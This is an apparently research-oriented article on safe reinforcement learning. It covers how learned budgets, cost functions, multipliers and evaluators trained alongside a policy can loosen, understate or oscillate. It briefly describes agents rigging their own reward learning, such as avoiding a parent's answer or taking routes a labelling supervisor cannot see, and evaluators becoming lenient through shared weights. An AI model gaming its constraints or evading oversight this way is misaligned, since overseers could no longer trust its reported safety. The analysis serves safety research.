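# Safety constraints trained together with the policy they limit

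## How a constraint enters training, and which parts of it can be learned

Reinforcement learning trains a system to act by trial and error. The system tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action, or assigning probabilities to actions, in each situation. Engineers use this method for robots, communication networks and language models, and in all of these some ways of getting reward do harm. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of the field that adds a constraint, which is a limit on how much harm the policy may do in getting reward.

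In the simplest case, the designer specifies the constraint beforehand and it stays fixed during training. Other methods learn part of it while the policy trains: how much harm to allow, what counts as harm, how heavily to penalise it, or a judge that decides whether an output is acceptable. Training then optimises the policy for reward while the constraint is still being learned, partly from data the policy produced. This could weaken the constraint. Whether it does depends heavily on which part is learned and what causes that part to change.

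### Reward, cost and budget

Most work in the field states the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the actions open in each state, the probabilities of passing from one state to the next, and the reward for each step. The constrained version attaches a second number to each step, the cost, which measures harm or rule-breaking. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, look among the policies whose expected total cost stays within a limit for the one with the highest expected total reward. For a single cost, the problem is:

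maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is its expected total reward, and J_C(π) is its expected total cost. The budget d is the largest expected total cost that the rule permits.

Many designers instead subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) notes that an agent with a collision penalty of −100 may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if the designer got the scale of the penalty wrong. A separate budget lets the designer state the limit in units of harm, without guessing how much reward is at stake.

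The budget d limits only the average cost across runs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint hard when the budget equals the lowest cost any run can have, usually zero, and soft when it is higher. Under a soft constraint, a single run may go far over d as long as such runs are rare enough that the average stays below it.

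### The multiplier as a price

To train under a constraint, many methods fold it back into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The bracket is the overspend. It is positive when the policy's expected cost exceeds the budget and negative when there is room to spare. The multiplier λ, which never falls below zero, converts a unit of overspend into a loss of reward. Training alternates between two steps. The policy changes so as to raise L, which amounts to seeking reward minus λ times cost. Then the multiplier changes so as to lower L:

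λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a small step size. While cost runs above the budget the penalty grows, and while cost runs below it the penalty shrinks. This is primal-dual training. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a recent method for teams of agents, still builds on it in almost the same letters.

Bista calls λ a "learned price" and gives the example of a drone that serves mobile users. In a congested cell, flying to the busiest spot at high power brings 5.2 more reward and 1.4 more cost than the policy's average from that state. Hovering brings 2.8 more reward and 0.2 more cost than the same average. Reward alone favours the busy spot. At λ = 4, subtracting λ times the extra cost leaves −0.4 for the busy spot and 2.0 for hovering, so training shifts the policy towards hovering.

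So even a constraint with a fixed budget and a fixed cost function has one part that moves during training.

### An example with two actions

In a much smaller example, each run consists of one choice between a safe action, with reward 1 and cost 0, and a risky action, with reward 3 and cost 1. The policy takes the risky action with probability p, so its expected reward is (1 − p) + 3p = 1 + 2p and its expected cost is p. The budget for expected cost is 0.1.

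Reward rises with p, so the best allowed policy spends the whole budget: p = 0.1, with an expected reward of 1.2. To find the multiplier, put these quantities into the Lagrangian and collect the terms in p:

L = 1 + 2p − λ(p − 0.1) = 1 + 0.1λ + (2 − λ)p

If λ is below 2, the last term is positive and the policy does best with p = 1. If λ is above 2, it does best with p = 0. Only at λ = 2 does the penalty exactly cancel the extra reward from risk, so only there can a policy with p = 0.1 be a best response. At that price every value of p gives the same L. What singles out p = 0.1 is the multiplier's own update, which stands still only when cost equals the budget. (Such a knife-edge invites oscillation.)

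The multiplier's value of 2 is also the rate at which reward rises with the budget. Raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.2 would allow p = 0.2 and a reward of 1.4, an increase of 0.2 in reward for 0.1 in budget. More generally, *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) describes optimal multipliers as measures of how sensitive the objective is to a shift in the constraint. A high multiplier therefore means that the policy could gain a lot of reward from a looser constraint.

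### Why designers leave parts of the constraint open

The example takes for granted that someone knows the number 0.1 and knows which action is risky. In practice either may be missing.

The right threshold is often unknown because it depends on a trade-off that nobody has measured. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) gives the example of a system that must decide how to divide one budget among many users. It also studies a robot that must spend set amounts of time in two areas while maximising its time in a third. It may be impossible to meet both required times, and the designer may find this out only by training.

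Danger can be just as hard to define. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car merging onto a highway, where the safe distance to other cars shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows in bad weather. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, add that some driving harms, such as an uncomfortable manoeuvre, depend partly on human preference. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that experts who could define the danger may be unavailable, or may see only part of a changing environment and write rules that are too strict or that miss a risk.

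These remain good reasons even if joint training turns out to be hazardous, because a badly guessed fixed constraint can also permit harm.

### What updates each part

Five parts of the mechanism can be learned. The table gives a typical update for each and shows whether that update includes the policy's reward. In the first row, h(d) is the relaxation cost, a penalty that the designer fixes for moving the budget away from its stated level.

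| Learned part | What training does to it | Is the policy's reward in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget d | Moves d in the direction λ − h′(d), to raise J_R − h(d) subject to J_C ≤ d | Yes, budget and policy share one objective |
| Cost function | Fits human comparisons and safety labels, or separates the policy's behaviour from an expert's | No |
| Safety critic, a network that predicts the future cost of an action | Reduces the squared error between predicted and estimated future cost | No, unless it shares features with a reward predictor |
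| Multiplier λ | Adds η(J_C − d), with a floor at zero | No |
| Evaluator, a model that scores a language model's outputs | Raises the score of the output people preferred above the score of the one they rejected | No, unless it shares weights with the policy |

The first row gives the update rule for the budget, which is Ding and colleagues' rule rewritten for a cost budget. Reward enters the update direction λ − h′(d) only through λ, which at the optimum equals the additional reward that one more unit of budget would allow. The more reward the policy can gain by taking risks, the more strongly training raises the budget, and only the relaxation cost counteracts this.

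The cost function usually comes from people. Li and colleagues show annotators pairs of runs, ask which is preferable, and also have them label each run safe or unsafe. Yifru and Baheri start from a logical rule with unknown values, such as "always stay at least x away from the obstacle". A human expert labels runs of the current policy, and a search procedure finds values that match the labels. Other methods use demonstrations. In the scheme that Liu and colleagues survey, if the policy crosses a region that the experts always avoid, the algorithm infers that the region is off limits, retrains the policy, and repeats until the policy behaves like the experts. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) does this with a network trained by regression towards 1 on the learner's behaviour and −1 on the expert's.

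None of these losses favours a cost function because it permits high-reward behaviour. Reward still influences the cost function indirectly, because much of the data comes from the policy's runs, which concentrate on high-reward behaviour.

Whether a safety critic is trained separately from reward depends on the architecture. *Safety Modulation* (2025) trains its critic by squared error on cost, with an extra term meant to keep the critic from overestimating future risk. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) predicts reward and cost from shared features, and the loss for those features includes both prediction errors. Reward therefore affects the features, but only as a quantity to predict accurately. The loss does not favour lowering the cost estimate so that the policy can collect more reward.

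In theory, the multiplier λ looks like the safest part to learn. In the update that Girstl and colleagues use, the change in λ depends only on the episode's cost minus the budget. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single number with a neural network that can give each state its own multiplier, but constraint violations still drive the update.

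The evaluator's loss in the table is the standard one for reward models, which Bista describes in his chapter on human feedback. It depends only on the outputs and the human choice between them. But when the evaluator shares weights with the policy, every training step that raises the policy's reward also changes the evaluator, whatever the evaluator's own loss contains.

### Three ways to end up with too much harm

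A policy trained this way can exceed the intended limit for three reasons, each with its own remedy. The two-action example can illustrate all three.

A *loosened rule* is one whose budget or cost function has changed to permit more harm. If training raises the budget from 0.1 to 0.5, the best policy takes the risky action half the time. That policy obeys the new rule, so the change is visible only by comparison with the original 0.1.

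*Understated cost.* The constraint is unchanged, but the learned estimate of cost falls below the true cost. Suppose the model estimates the cost of the risky action at 0.2 when it is really 1. A policy that takes this action with probability p then has an estimated cost of 0.2p, which stays within the limit of 0.1 up to p = 0.5. At that point the training log shows a cost of 0.1, while the true cost is 0.5. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies this underestimation as a key cause of violations during training, even where a safe optimal policy exists.

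The penalty is too weak when the rule and the estimate are both right but the multiplier is too low to hold the policy to the budget. At λ = 1.5, the policy still gains from risk, so it goes to p = 1. This failure is the easiest to notice because the measured cost is above the budget. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a related problem in which the policy may not match the expert's even when the learned constraint matches the true one, because training is sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate.

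Costs can be underestimated even without pressure from reward. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) traces this to ordinary noise in a safety critic. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 1, and the critic independently estimates each cost as 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two averages 0.75. A procedure that picks the action with the lowest predicted cost therefore tends to pick one whose cost is underestimated.

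How much damage this does depends on which cost is used to update the multiplier. If λ is updated from the measured cost, as in the rule of Girstl and colleagues, it can compensate for a critic that underestimates cost. In the example, λ would rise to 10, where even an estimated cost of 0.2 cancels the extra reward of 2, and it would settle only when the true cost was back at 0.1. *SafeDiSTL* likewise uses the undivided cost to update the multiplier, although it divides the cost among agents to update the policy. This correction is unavailable when the cost function itself is learned and the true cost is not used in training, because the policy and the multiplier then both rely on the same wrong estimate.

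A policy can satisfy a learned constraint and still violate the intended one, because training enforces the limit on the learned cost. The convergence theorem of Li and colleagues, for instance, guarantees a locally optimal policy for the problem with the learned constraint, but does not establish that this constraint matches the true one. Good labels alone do not ensure a match. Suppose a policy produces three equally likely runs with true costs of 0, 10 and 110, and the limit on average cost is 20. The true average is 40, so the policy violates the limit. A model that assigns the runs costs of 0, 10 and 26 ranks them correctly and puts each on the right side of 20, but its average is 12, so the policy satisfies the learned constraint.

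Li and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 20. A baseline that learned its cost function from comparisons by the standard method met its learned constraint, but its true cost settled at 26.97. The same kind of training with the true cost function reached 20.70, so a weak penalty does not explain the excess. Another method was too cautious, with a true cost of only 8.20 and a return of 5.78, compared with a return of 23.50 for training on the true cost.

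## Analysis: what reward maximisation does to a constraint it can change

In Li and colleagues' navigation task, the baseline that exceeded its limit had learned its cost function from comparisons, using a loss with no reward term. A designer can also train the constraint on the same objective as the policy. One line of calculus then gives the direction the constraint moves.

### The sign of the gradient

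In ordinary primal-dual training, the budget d in the Lagrangian L = J_R − λ(J_C − d) is a constant. Suppose the designer makes d trainable and moves it, like the policy, in the direction that raises L. The budget appears only in the term +λd, so

∂L/∂d = λ ≥ 0

and each update is d ← d + ηλ. Since λ never falls below zero, every step raises the budget or leaves it where it is. No measurement of harm, however bad, can produce a step down.

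λ sets the size of each step and is also the rate at which reward rises with the budget, so the budget rises fastest where it most limits the policy's reward. It stops rising when λ reaches zero, which happens once the budget is loose enough that the policy would stay within it without any penalty.

In the two-action example, the risky action brings 2 more reward than the safe one and has a cost of 1, and the budget d starts at 0.1. If the policy and the multiplier λ adjust quickly enough to stay near their best values, λ remains at 2 for every budget below 1. With a step size of 0.01, each update adds 0.02 to d, so d reaches 1 after 45 updates. The policy can then take the risky action every time without violating the constraint. *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) reaches the same result in supervised learning, where the problem becomes unconstrained if relaxing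 the constraint carries no penalty.

All this depends on whether d is trained to raise L, as the policy is, or to lower it, as the multiplier is. If d were trained to lower L, it would shrink by ηλ at each step and could end up too low for any policy to satisfy the constraint.

The derivation for a learned cost function is similar. Let φ be the weights of the network that estimates cost, and Ĵ_C the policy's estimated total cost. If training adjusts φ to raise L, the gradient is

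∇_φ L = −λ ∇_φ Ĵ_C

A small step in this direction changes the estimate by about −ηλ‖∇_φ Ĵ_C‖², which is never positive. The true cost does not appear in the expression. Training the budget therefore loosens the rule, and training the cost function this way makes it understate the cost. The understated cost is harder to notice, because an engineer can see the budget rising in the training log, whereas a falling cost estimate looks like a policy that is getting safer.

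Let ĉ be the estimated cost of the risky action, starting at its true value of 1. If the policy takes that action with probability p and λ is the multiplier on the constraint, the gradient on ĉ is −λp. As ĉ falls, the unchanged budget of 0.1 permits p = 0.1/ĉ, and the multiplier that balances reward against estimated cost is λ = 2/ĉ. The gradient is therefore −0.2/ĉ², so ĉ falls faster as it gets smaller. The gradient's magnitude is 0.2 at the start and 0.8 once ĉ has halved. This continues until ĉ reaches 0.1, at which point the policy always takes the risky action.

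Training on correct labels can keep the estimate from falling so far. Suppose the training objective also subtracts β(ĉ − 1)², the squared error against those labels. The pull of the labels then balances the pull of the reward where 2β(1 − ĉ) = 0.2/ĉ². With β = 1, an estimate that starts at 1 settles at about 0.87, and the policy takes the risky action 11.5% of the time instead of 10%. With β = 0.5, there is no balance point above 0.1, so the estimate falls to 0.1. The labels are equally accurate in both cases, so the different outcomes come from how heavily the objective weights label error relative to the reward at stake.

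### When such a gradient exists

These formulas assume that the training software differentiates L with respect to the budget or the cost function. Most software doesn't.

An ordinary policy-gradient method samples an output, scores it, and makes it more or less likely in proportion to the score. The method treats the score as a fixed number, so no gradient flows back into whatever produced it. *ZeroVLN* (2026), a method for training navigation systems, makes this explicit with a stop-gradient operator, which makes the software treat a quantity as a constant. It trains a vision-language model and a separate action policy on the same score but keeps their gradient paths separate, so the action policy's gradients cannot directly alter the vision-language model's choices.

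The same holds for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model fitted to human comparisons scores a language model's outputs. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the policy maximises expected reward while the reward model stays fixed. The paper's own method instead trains the policy to find responses that expose weaknesses in the reward model, and trains the reward model to rank and calibrate those responses better. Joint training with opposed aims can therefore push an evaluator towards accuracy.

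With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the network that chooses the action (the actor) is trained with a gradient that passes through the critic. The software differentiates the critic's output with respect to the action, to find which change of action would improve the critic's prediction, and passes the result back to the actor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (2015) specifies that the actor's update ignores the gradients on the critic's own weights. The software can compute those gradients in the same backward pass, but the update doesn't change the critic because the actor's optimiser does not hold the critic's weights. If someone added a safety critic's weights to that optimiser by mistake, each actor update would also lower the predicted cost, by the formula above. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz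 and colleagues, 2020) puts a stop-gradient around everything in the actor's loss that comes from the critic, which prevents this even if the optimiser holds the critic's weights.

Shared weights reopen it. Let a single set of weights θ determine both the policy π_θ and the score s_θ(y) that an evaluator gives to output y. The full gradient of the expected score has two terms:

E[s_θ(y) ∇ log π_θ(y)] + E[∇ s_θ(y)]

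The first term makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The second makes the evaluator more lenient by raising the scores of outputs the policy already produces. Standard policy-gradient code computes only the first term, but a step along it still changes θ, which the evaluator also depends on. For a small step, the score of a given output changes by η times the inner product of the first term with ∇ s_θ. This product can have either sign, so only experiments can show whether the evaluator becomes more lenient.

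Checking a system for this hazard requires reading its update rule, because the written objective can mislead. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) states its goal as maximising expected reward over both the policy and the reward model. Taken literally, that would favour a reward model that scores everything highly. The procedure is safer, because the step that updates the reward model holds the policy fixed and aims to keep the reward model accurate in distinguishing the policy's responses.

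Reward maximisation can also change a constraint in a less obvious way, through the policy's own learning step. *DRILL* (2026) trains a world model, a learned simulator in which a policy practises. It adjusts the simulator so that the policy, after one practice update, earns a high return in the target environment. This requires a meta-gradient, the derivative of the later return with respect to the simulator's weights, taken through the policy's update. The simulator is scored on returns from the target environment, not on returns it generates itself.

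Measuring reward in the real environment would not safeguard a cost function trained in the same way, on reward alone, because reward gained through harm is still real reward. Training would favour the cost function that let the next policy earn the most reward, so the cost function would tend to stop flagging harm that increases reward.

Calian and colleagues limit the meta-gradient to tuning how fast the multiplier λ responds to violations, and they keep the threshold fixed. The multiplier's learning rate passes through an exponential, so it stays positive and a violation still raises λ. The outer loss is the critic's squared prediction error, whose derivative can raise or lower the learning rate, so it does not push steadily towards leniency. A slow multiplier could still leave the penalty too weak for a long time. They accept some of this by design, because they address constraints whose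 violation is undesirable but not catastrophic.

### Influence through the data

Even with every gradient path closed, the policy still affects the constraint by determining which data the constraint learns from. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse an agent that learns its reward function while it maximises reward. They call the learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can shift what it expects to learn, and uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment.

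One experiment places an agent in a grid of twelve squares. The agent does not know whether it should become a banker, with a reward of 10 for collecting some money, or a doctor, with a reward of 1 for collecting a stethoscope. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The agent can find out which career is correct by visiting a parent. In one version, both parents would answer "doctor", and the agent's model of the environment already includes this. The agent learns to avoid asking, because until it has an answer, the learning process gives each career a probability of one half, and going straight for the money counts as 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the correct reward function, the same behaviour scores −0.1. An agent that cannot influence its learning process goes for the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

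A learned cost function could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a robot learns what is forbidden from a supervisor who labels whatever she sees. If the robot maximises reward under the final cost function, it gains by taking routes where she cannot see it. This happens only if the cost function is learned within the period whose total reward the robot maximises. Training usually alternates between updating the policy and updating the cost function. Each policy update treats the current cost function as fixed, so the policy gets no credit for its later effect on the labels.

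Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy, in which the agent uses the reward function it would have learned under some fixed default policy. They concede that this requires much careful specification in advance, and that a learning process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward for anyone who wants humans to correct the agent during training.

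### Resilient constrained reinforcement learning

Ding and colleagues' method, resilient constrained reinforcement learning, deliberately lets training relax a constraint, with a penalty for relaxing it. The method is for designers who can state a nominal limit but do not know whether any policy can meet it. The name comes from ecology, where resilient systems adapt to a disturbance by changing how they operate.

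They write constraints as minimum amounts of something useful, so relaxing them lowers a threshold. Relaxing a budget d on harm means raising d. Let d₀ be the nominal budget, u = d − d₀ the relaxation, and V(u) the highest expected reward of any policy whose expected cost is at most d₀ + u.

V never falls as u grows, because a policy that meets a tight budget also meets a looser one. V is also concave, so each further unit of relaxation adds no more reward than the one before. Informally, if a coin toss at the start of each run decides between the best policies for two budgets, expected reward and expected cost are both halfway between those of the two policies. The best policy for the halfway budget must therefore earn at least as much expected reward as this mixture. The proof uses occupancy measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. Reward and cost are linear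 in these frequencies, and any mixture of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some single policy.

The multiplier is the slope of V. Where V has a corner, the multiplier is a subgradient, the slope of a line that touches the curve there without crossing it. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* proves the corresponding result for supervised learning. In the two-action example, V rises with slope 2 until the budget reaches 1 and is flat afterwards, so the multiplier at the corner can be any number from 0 to 2.

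What stops the budget from running to that corner is the relaxation cost h(u), a convex function that is zero when u = 0. Training then maximises J_R − h(u) subject to J_C ≤ d₀ + u. The solution, which Ding and colleagues call a resilient equilibrium after Hounie and colleagues, satisfies

h′(u) = λ

At this point, relaxing the constraint by one more unit would add as much penalty as reward. Such a point exists under mild conditions, and it is unique if h is strictly convex.

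The equilibrium relaxes even constraints that could be met. In the examples Hounie and colleagues give, with the relaxation penalty h(u) = u²/2, it barely relaxes a constraint that is easy to meet, relaxes an impossible one until a solution exists, and substantially relaxes one that is feasible but greatly reduces reward. The derivative of this penalty is zero at u = 0, so the equilibrium relaxes every constraint with a positive multiplier at least a little. The method relaxes constraints most where meeting them would reduce reward most, and those may be exactly the constraints that matter for safety.

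### The joint update and its guarantees

The first algorithm of Ding and colleagues starts from a uniformly random policy with no relaxation and a multiplier of zero. Each round applies the usual primal-dual updates to the policy and the multiplier, with d₀ + u as the budget, and changes the relaxation by η(λ − h′(u)). (All three updates also keep their variables within allowed ranges.)

When cost exceeds the current budget, λ therefore rises, which both makes the policy more cautious and loosens the rule. The looser rule shrinks the measured excess, which slows the rise in λ. The relaxation cost determines how much of the adjustment comes from loosening the rule.

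Ding and colleagues prove that, over T rounds with step size 1/√T, the average shortfall in J_R − h(u) from the optimum and the average constraint violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T. Four times as many rounds halve the bound on each. The theorem measures violations against the relaxed budget in each round, so it shows that the policy comes to obey the rule that training is producing. How far that rule ends up from the nominal one depends entirely on h.

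An average can also hide a policy that swings between caution and recklessness, which Ding and colleagues recognise as a problem in safety-critical systems. To damp these swings, their second algorithm keeps extra copies of the policy, the relaxation and the multiplier. It takes a predictive step, computes the gradients at the predicted point, and uses them for the real step. They prove that the squared distance between the latest values and the set of solutions shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t rounds, so the final policy is itself close to optimal.

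The second theorem needs stronger assumptions. The relaxation cost must be strongly convex, which means curved by at least a fixed amount everywhere. All optimal policies must visit the states with the same frequencies, every state must have some chance of being the starting state, and the step size must be small enough. Both theorems cover problems with finitely many states and actions and use exact values for reward and cost. Ding and colleagues leave sample-based versions to future work.

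### What the experiments show

Ding and colleagues first generate a random problem with 20 states and 5 actions. The nominal constraint requires a total utility of at least 8, but no policy can reach more than 5.56. The relaxation cost is αu², where u is the amount of relaxation and α is 0.03, 0.2 or 1. Higher values of α lead to less relaxation, as the theory predicts. The second algorithm converges for all three values. The first algorithm converges for 0.2 and 1 but oscillates for 0.03, so a low α also makes its training less stable.

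In the smaller of the two versions of the robot-monitoring task, the robot moves between three locations, and the constraints set minimum scores for two of them. A step at the first constrained location earns 1 and a step at the second earns 1.2. The scores must reach 7 and 9 respectively. Each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the weights add up to 10. The constraints therefore require 70% of the weighted time at one location and 75% at the other, which is impossible. With α = 0.1, both algorithms relax the two constraints by different amounts, depending on how hard each constraint is to meet.

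The larger version uses a grid of 100 squares with three areas and the same two required scores. Without its relaxation step, the second algorithm produced a policy that ignored the area it was supposed to maximise time in. The full method, with α = 0.08, produced a policy that divided its time among all three areas and earned more reward.

These results are good evidence for relaxing constraints that no policy can meet. However, all three problems start out infeasible, so some relaxation was unavoidable. None of them tests what the method does to a sound limit that a policy could meet by giving up some reward. Only the theory covers that case, and it predicts that the method will relax the limit.

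Supervised learning provides stronger evidence that a guessed constraint can be harmful in itself. Hounie and colleagues trained classifiers on randomly shifted images of handwritten digits, with constraints that required robustness to several transformations, most of them irrelevant. Accuracy was 93.74% with fixed constraints, lower than the 94.64% achieved with no constraints, while relaxed constraints raised it to 95.21%.

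Another of their experiments shows who may be worse off when a constraint is relaxed. It used federated learning, in which many clients train one model together without pooling their data. A constraint kept each client's loss close to the average, and the method relaxed it most for clients with many examples from rare classes. In one setting, which used images of clothing, 92% of clients did better than the client of the same rank under the fixed constraint, by at most 4.8 percentage points of accuracy. The largest drop was 23.3 points. Relaxing a constraint meant to protect a minority can defeat its purpose, even if it raises the average.

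### How much protection a relaxation cost gives

The two-action example makes the strength of h easy to calculate. Let the relaxation cost be α(d − 0.1)². Its slope is 2α(d − 0.1) and the multiplier is 2, so the budget stops at

d = 0.1 + 1/α

as long as this is below 1. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026), which applies resilient learning to transformers, gives the general form: with a cost of (β/2)u², the best relaxation is λ/β. (The constraints in that paper require each layer to improve on the one before, and have nothing to do with harm.)

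For α = 5, the budget stops at 0.3, and the policy takes the risky action three times as often as the designer first allowed. For α = 1, the formula gives 1.1, which exceeds the risky action's maximum cost of 1, so the budget reaches 1 and the relaxation cost gives no protection. The table adds other values and shows the effect of making both rewards ten times larger, which raises the multiplier to 20.

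| α | Final budget | Final budget with rewards ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| No relaxation cost | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.2 |

The last column shows a problem with using the method as a safeguard. A value of α that looked adequate fails when the rewards grow, even though the harm stays the same. To choose α well, the designer has to know how much reward is at stake, but a separate budget was appealing because it made this knowledge unnecessary.

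Other shapes of h have their own difficulties. Hounie and colleagues show that, under a mild condition, a linear relaxation cost amounts to an ordinary fixed penalty. In the example, a linear cost above 2 per unit keeps the budget at 0.1, and any cost below 2 lets it rise to 1. An infinite cost restores the fixed constraint, along with the risk that no policy can meet it. A ceiling on d, such as 0.15, would be a compromise that limits the budget whatever the rewards.

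Both groups let the user choose the relaxation cost, and neither derives it from a judgement about how bad the extra harm would be. Their experiments try several values of α and report the trade-off. This is reasonable when the constraint is a preference about how a robot divides its time. But when the constraint protects people, choosing α amounts to deciding how much injury to accept for a given reward, and that choice deserves the same scrutiny the original budget would have received.

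The designer also cannot leave the choice of α to training. If α were trained to increase J_R − αu², the gradient with respect to α would be −u². α would then fall whenever the constraint was relaxed, which would raise the budget further and make α fall faster. The same argument applies to any parameter that sets the penalty for loosening the constraint, so the optimiser must leave at least one of these parameters fixed.

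### How far the analysis reaches

The sign results do not depend on the size or architecture of the policy. If an optimiser moves the budget d to raise L and nothing else acts on d, the budget cannot fall. The result for a learned cost function is a little weaker, because it holds only for small steps and other terms in the loss may outweigh the effect.

The predicted stopping points are less certain. They assume that λ equals the true slope of V, which requires the policy and the multiplier to be close to their best values for the current budget. Both may be far from those values while a large network is still training. If λ is temporarily too high, the budget rises too fast and stays too high unless there is a relaxation cost to bring it back down.

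Hounie and colleagues extend their guarantee to neural networks. They assume that the best achievable loss is a convex function of the relaxation, that the network can closely approximate any function in a broad class, and that averages over the training data are close to the true ones. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, they bound the error in the optimal value. Part of the bound is the penalty for the extra relaxation needed to cover the network's imperfect fit, so a steeper penalty, which protects the constraint better, tends to weaken the guarantee.

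A bound on the value also gives little information about whether the final network obeys its constraint. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* notes that dual methods converge in objective value even in non-convex problems, such as those neural networks pose, but cannot guarantee a feasible outcome. A network could therefore reach nearly the predicted reward while exceeding even its relaxed budget.

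The theory helps even less when the evaluator shares weights with the policy. Whether a policy update makes the evaluator more lenient then depends on which of the network's features both tasks use, and theorems about finite tables of states and actions do not cover that.

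## Analysis and simulation: oscillation of a learned penalty weight

Training updates both the policy and a trainable budget to increase the Lagrangian L, which loosens the budget. It updates the multiplier λ to decrease L, so λ rises whenever cost exceeds the budget, regardless of how much reward the policy earns.

The multiplier's weakness is that it responds late. It is a running total of past violations, so it is still small when a violation begins and peaks only when the violation ends. The peak penalty makes the policy more cautious than the limit requires. The multiplier then shrinks, and the policy drifts back into violation.

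### The cycle in the two-action example

As before, p is the probability of the risky action, which earns 2 more than the safe one, and the budget is 0.1. Suppose that p and λ both change continuously:

dp/dt = 2 − λ

dλ/dt = p − 0.1

Start at p = 0.2 and λ = 2. The penalty exactly cancels the extra reward, so p stands still for a moment, but cost is twice the budget and λ begins to rise. That pushes p down. When p gets back to 0.1, λ has climbed to its peak of 2.1, so p keeps falling until it reaches 0. By then λ is back at 2 and still falling, because the policy is under budget. It bottoms out at 1.9 as p passes 0.1 on the way up, and the cycle ends where it began. The exact solution is:

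p = 0.1 + 0.1 cos t

λ = 2 + 0.1 sin t

The penalty weight λ lags p by a quarter of a cycle. The average of p over a cycle equals the budget of 0.1, but the policy exceeds the budget half the time. The oscillation never decays because (p − 0.1)² + (λ − 2)² stays at 0.01.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found the same quarter-cycle lag while training a simulated four-legged robot, with the cost and multiplier oscillating throughout. They recognised it as a familiar fault of integral control, in which a controller responds only to the sum of past errors.

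A faster multiplier helps up to a point. If λ adapts four times as fast in the example, the same initial error in λ produces half the swing in p, and each cycle takes half as long. When Stooke and colleagues raised the multiplier's learning rate on a task with a cost limit of 50, the cost swings also became shorter and smaller and eventually disappeared, but the robot earned less reward at high learning rates. On another task, a rate of 0.1 made the penalty swing between extremes, which left the policy little chance to learn.

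### Discrete steps

Training happens in discrete steps, and the order of the updates matters. If each round computes both updates from the old values of p and λ, the squared distance from the balance point grows by a factor of 1 + η² per round, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, a cycle takes about 63 rounds, and each swing is about 37% larger than the one before. A policy that starts near the balance point, at p = 0.11 and λ = 2, reaches p = 0 after about 460 rounds. Since p cannot go below 0, the swings then stop growing, and p cycles permanently between 0 and about 0.22.

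If the update of λ uses the new p instead, the swings neither grow nor die out. Real implementations differ on this. Stooke and colleagues update λ first and use the new value in the policy step. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) uses the old λ for the policy step and the old policy's cost for the λ step, but adds a correction that counteracts the growth in the swings.

### Guarantees for the average policy and for the last one

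Each update adds η times the overspend to λ. Adding up T updates gives:

average overspend = (λ_T − λ_0) / (ηT)

This holds as long as λ stays above zero. If λ reaches zero, the average can only be lower. So if λ remains bounded, the average overspend shrinks towards zero or below, whatever the policy does. Unspent budget lowers λ, which allows an equal overspend later.

If training starts with no penalty (λ = 0) and η = 0.01, the formula implies that the policy must exceed the safety limit by a total of 200 before λ reaches 2. This takes about 222 updates if the policy takes the risky action every time.

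Many guarantees for primal-dual training, including the first theorem of Ding and colleagues, concern averages of this kind. They apply to a mixture, which picks one of the policies from training at random and follows it for a whole run. In the cycle above, the mixture takes the risky action 10% of the time and earns 1.2, the best reward the budget allows. Deploying it would require storing every policy that training produced. Averaging the weights of neural networks cannot replace the mixture, because the resulting network can behave quite differently.

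The cycle exceeds the budget by 0.032 on average, about a third of the budget, when the offsetting periods under budget are not subtracted. This continues for as long as training does.

A last-iterate guarantee is stronger because it means that the latest policy itself converges. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) prove one in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* for a modified multiplier in problems with finitely many states. They reward the policy for randomness so that it responds smoothly to λ, and they require the feedback between policy and multiplier to be weak enough that a disturbance shrinks each time it passes through the loop. Training is guaranteed to converge to the best policy within the budget only if one of the method's settings matches the optimal multiplier, which nobody knows beforehand.

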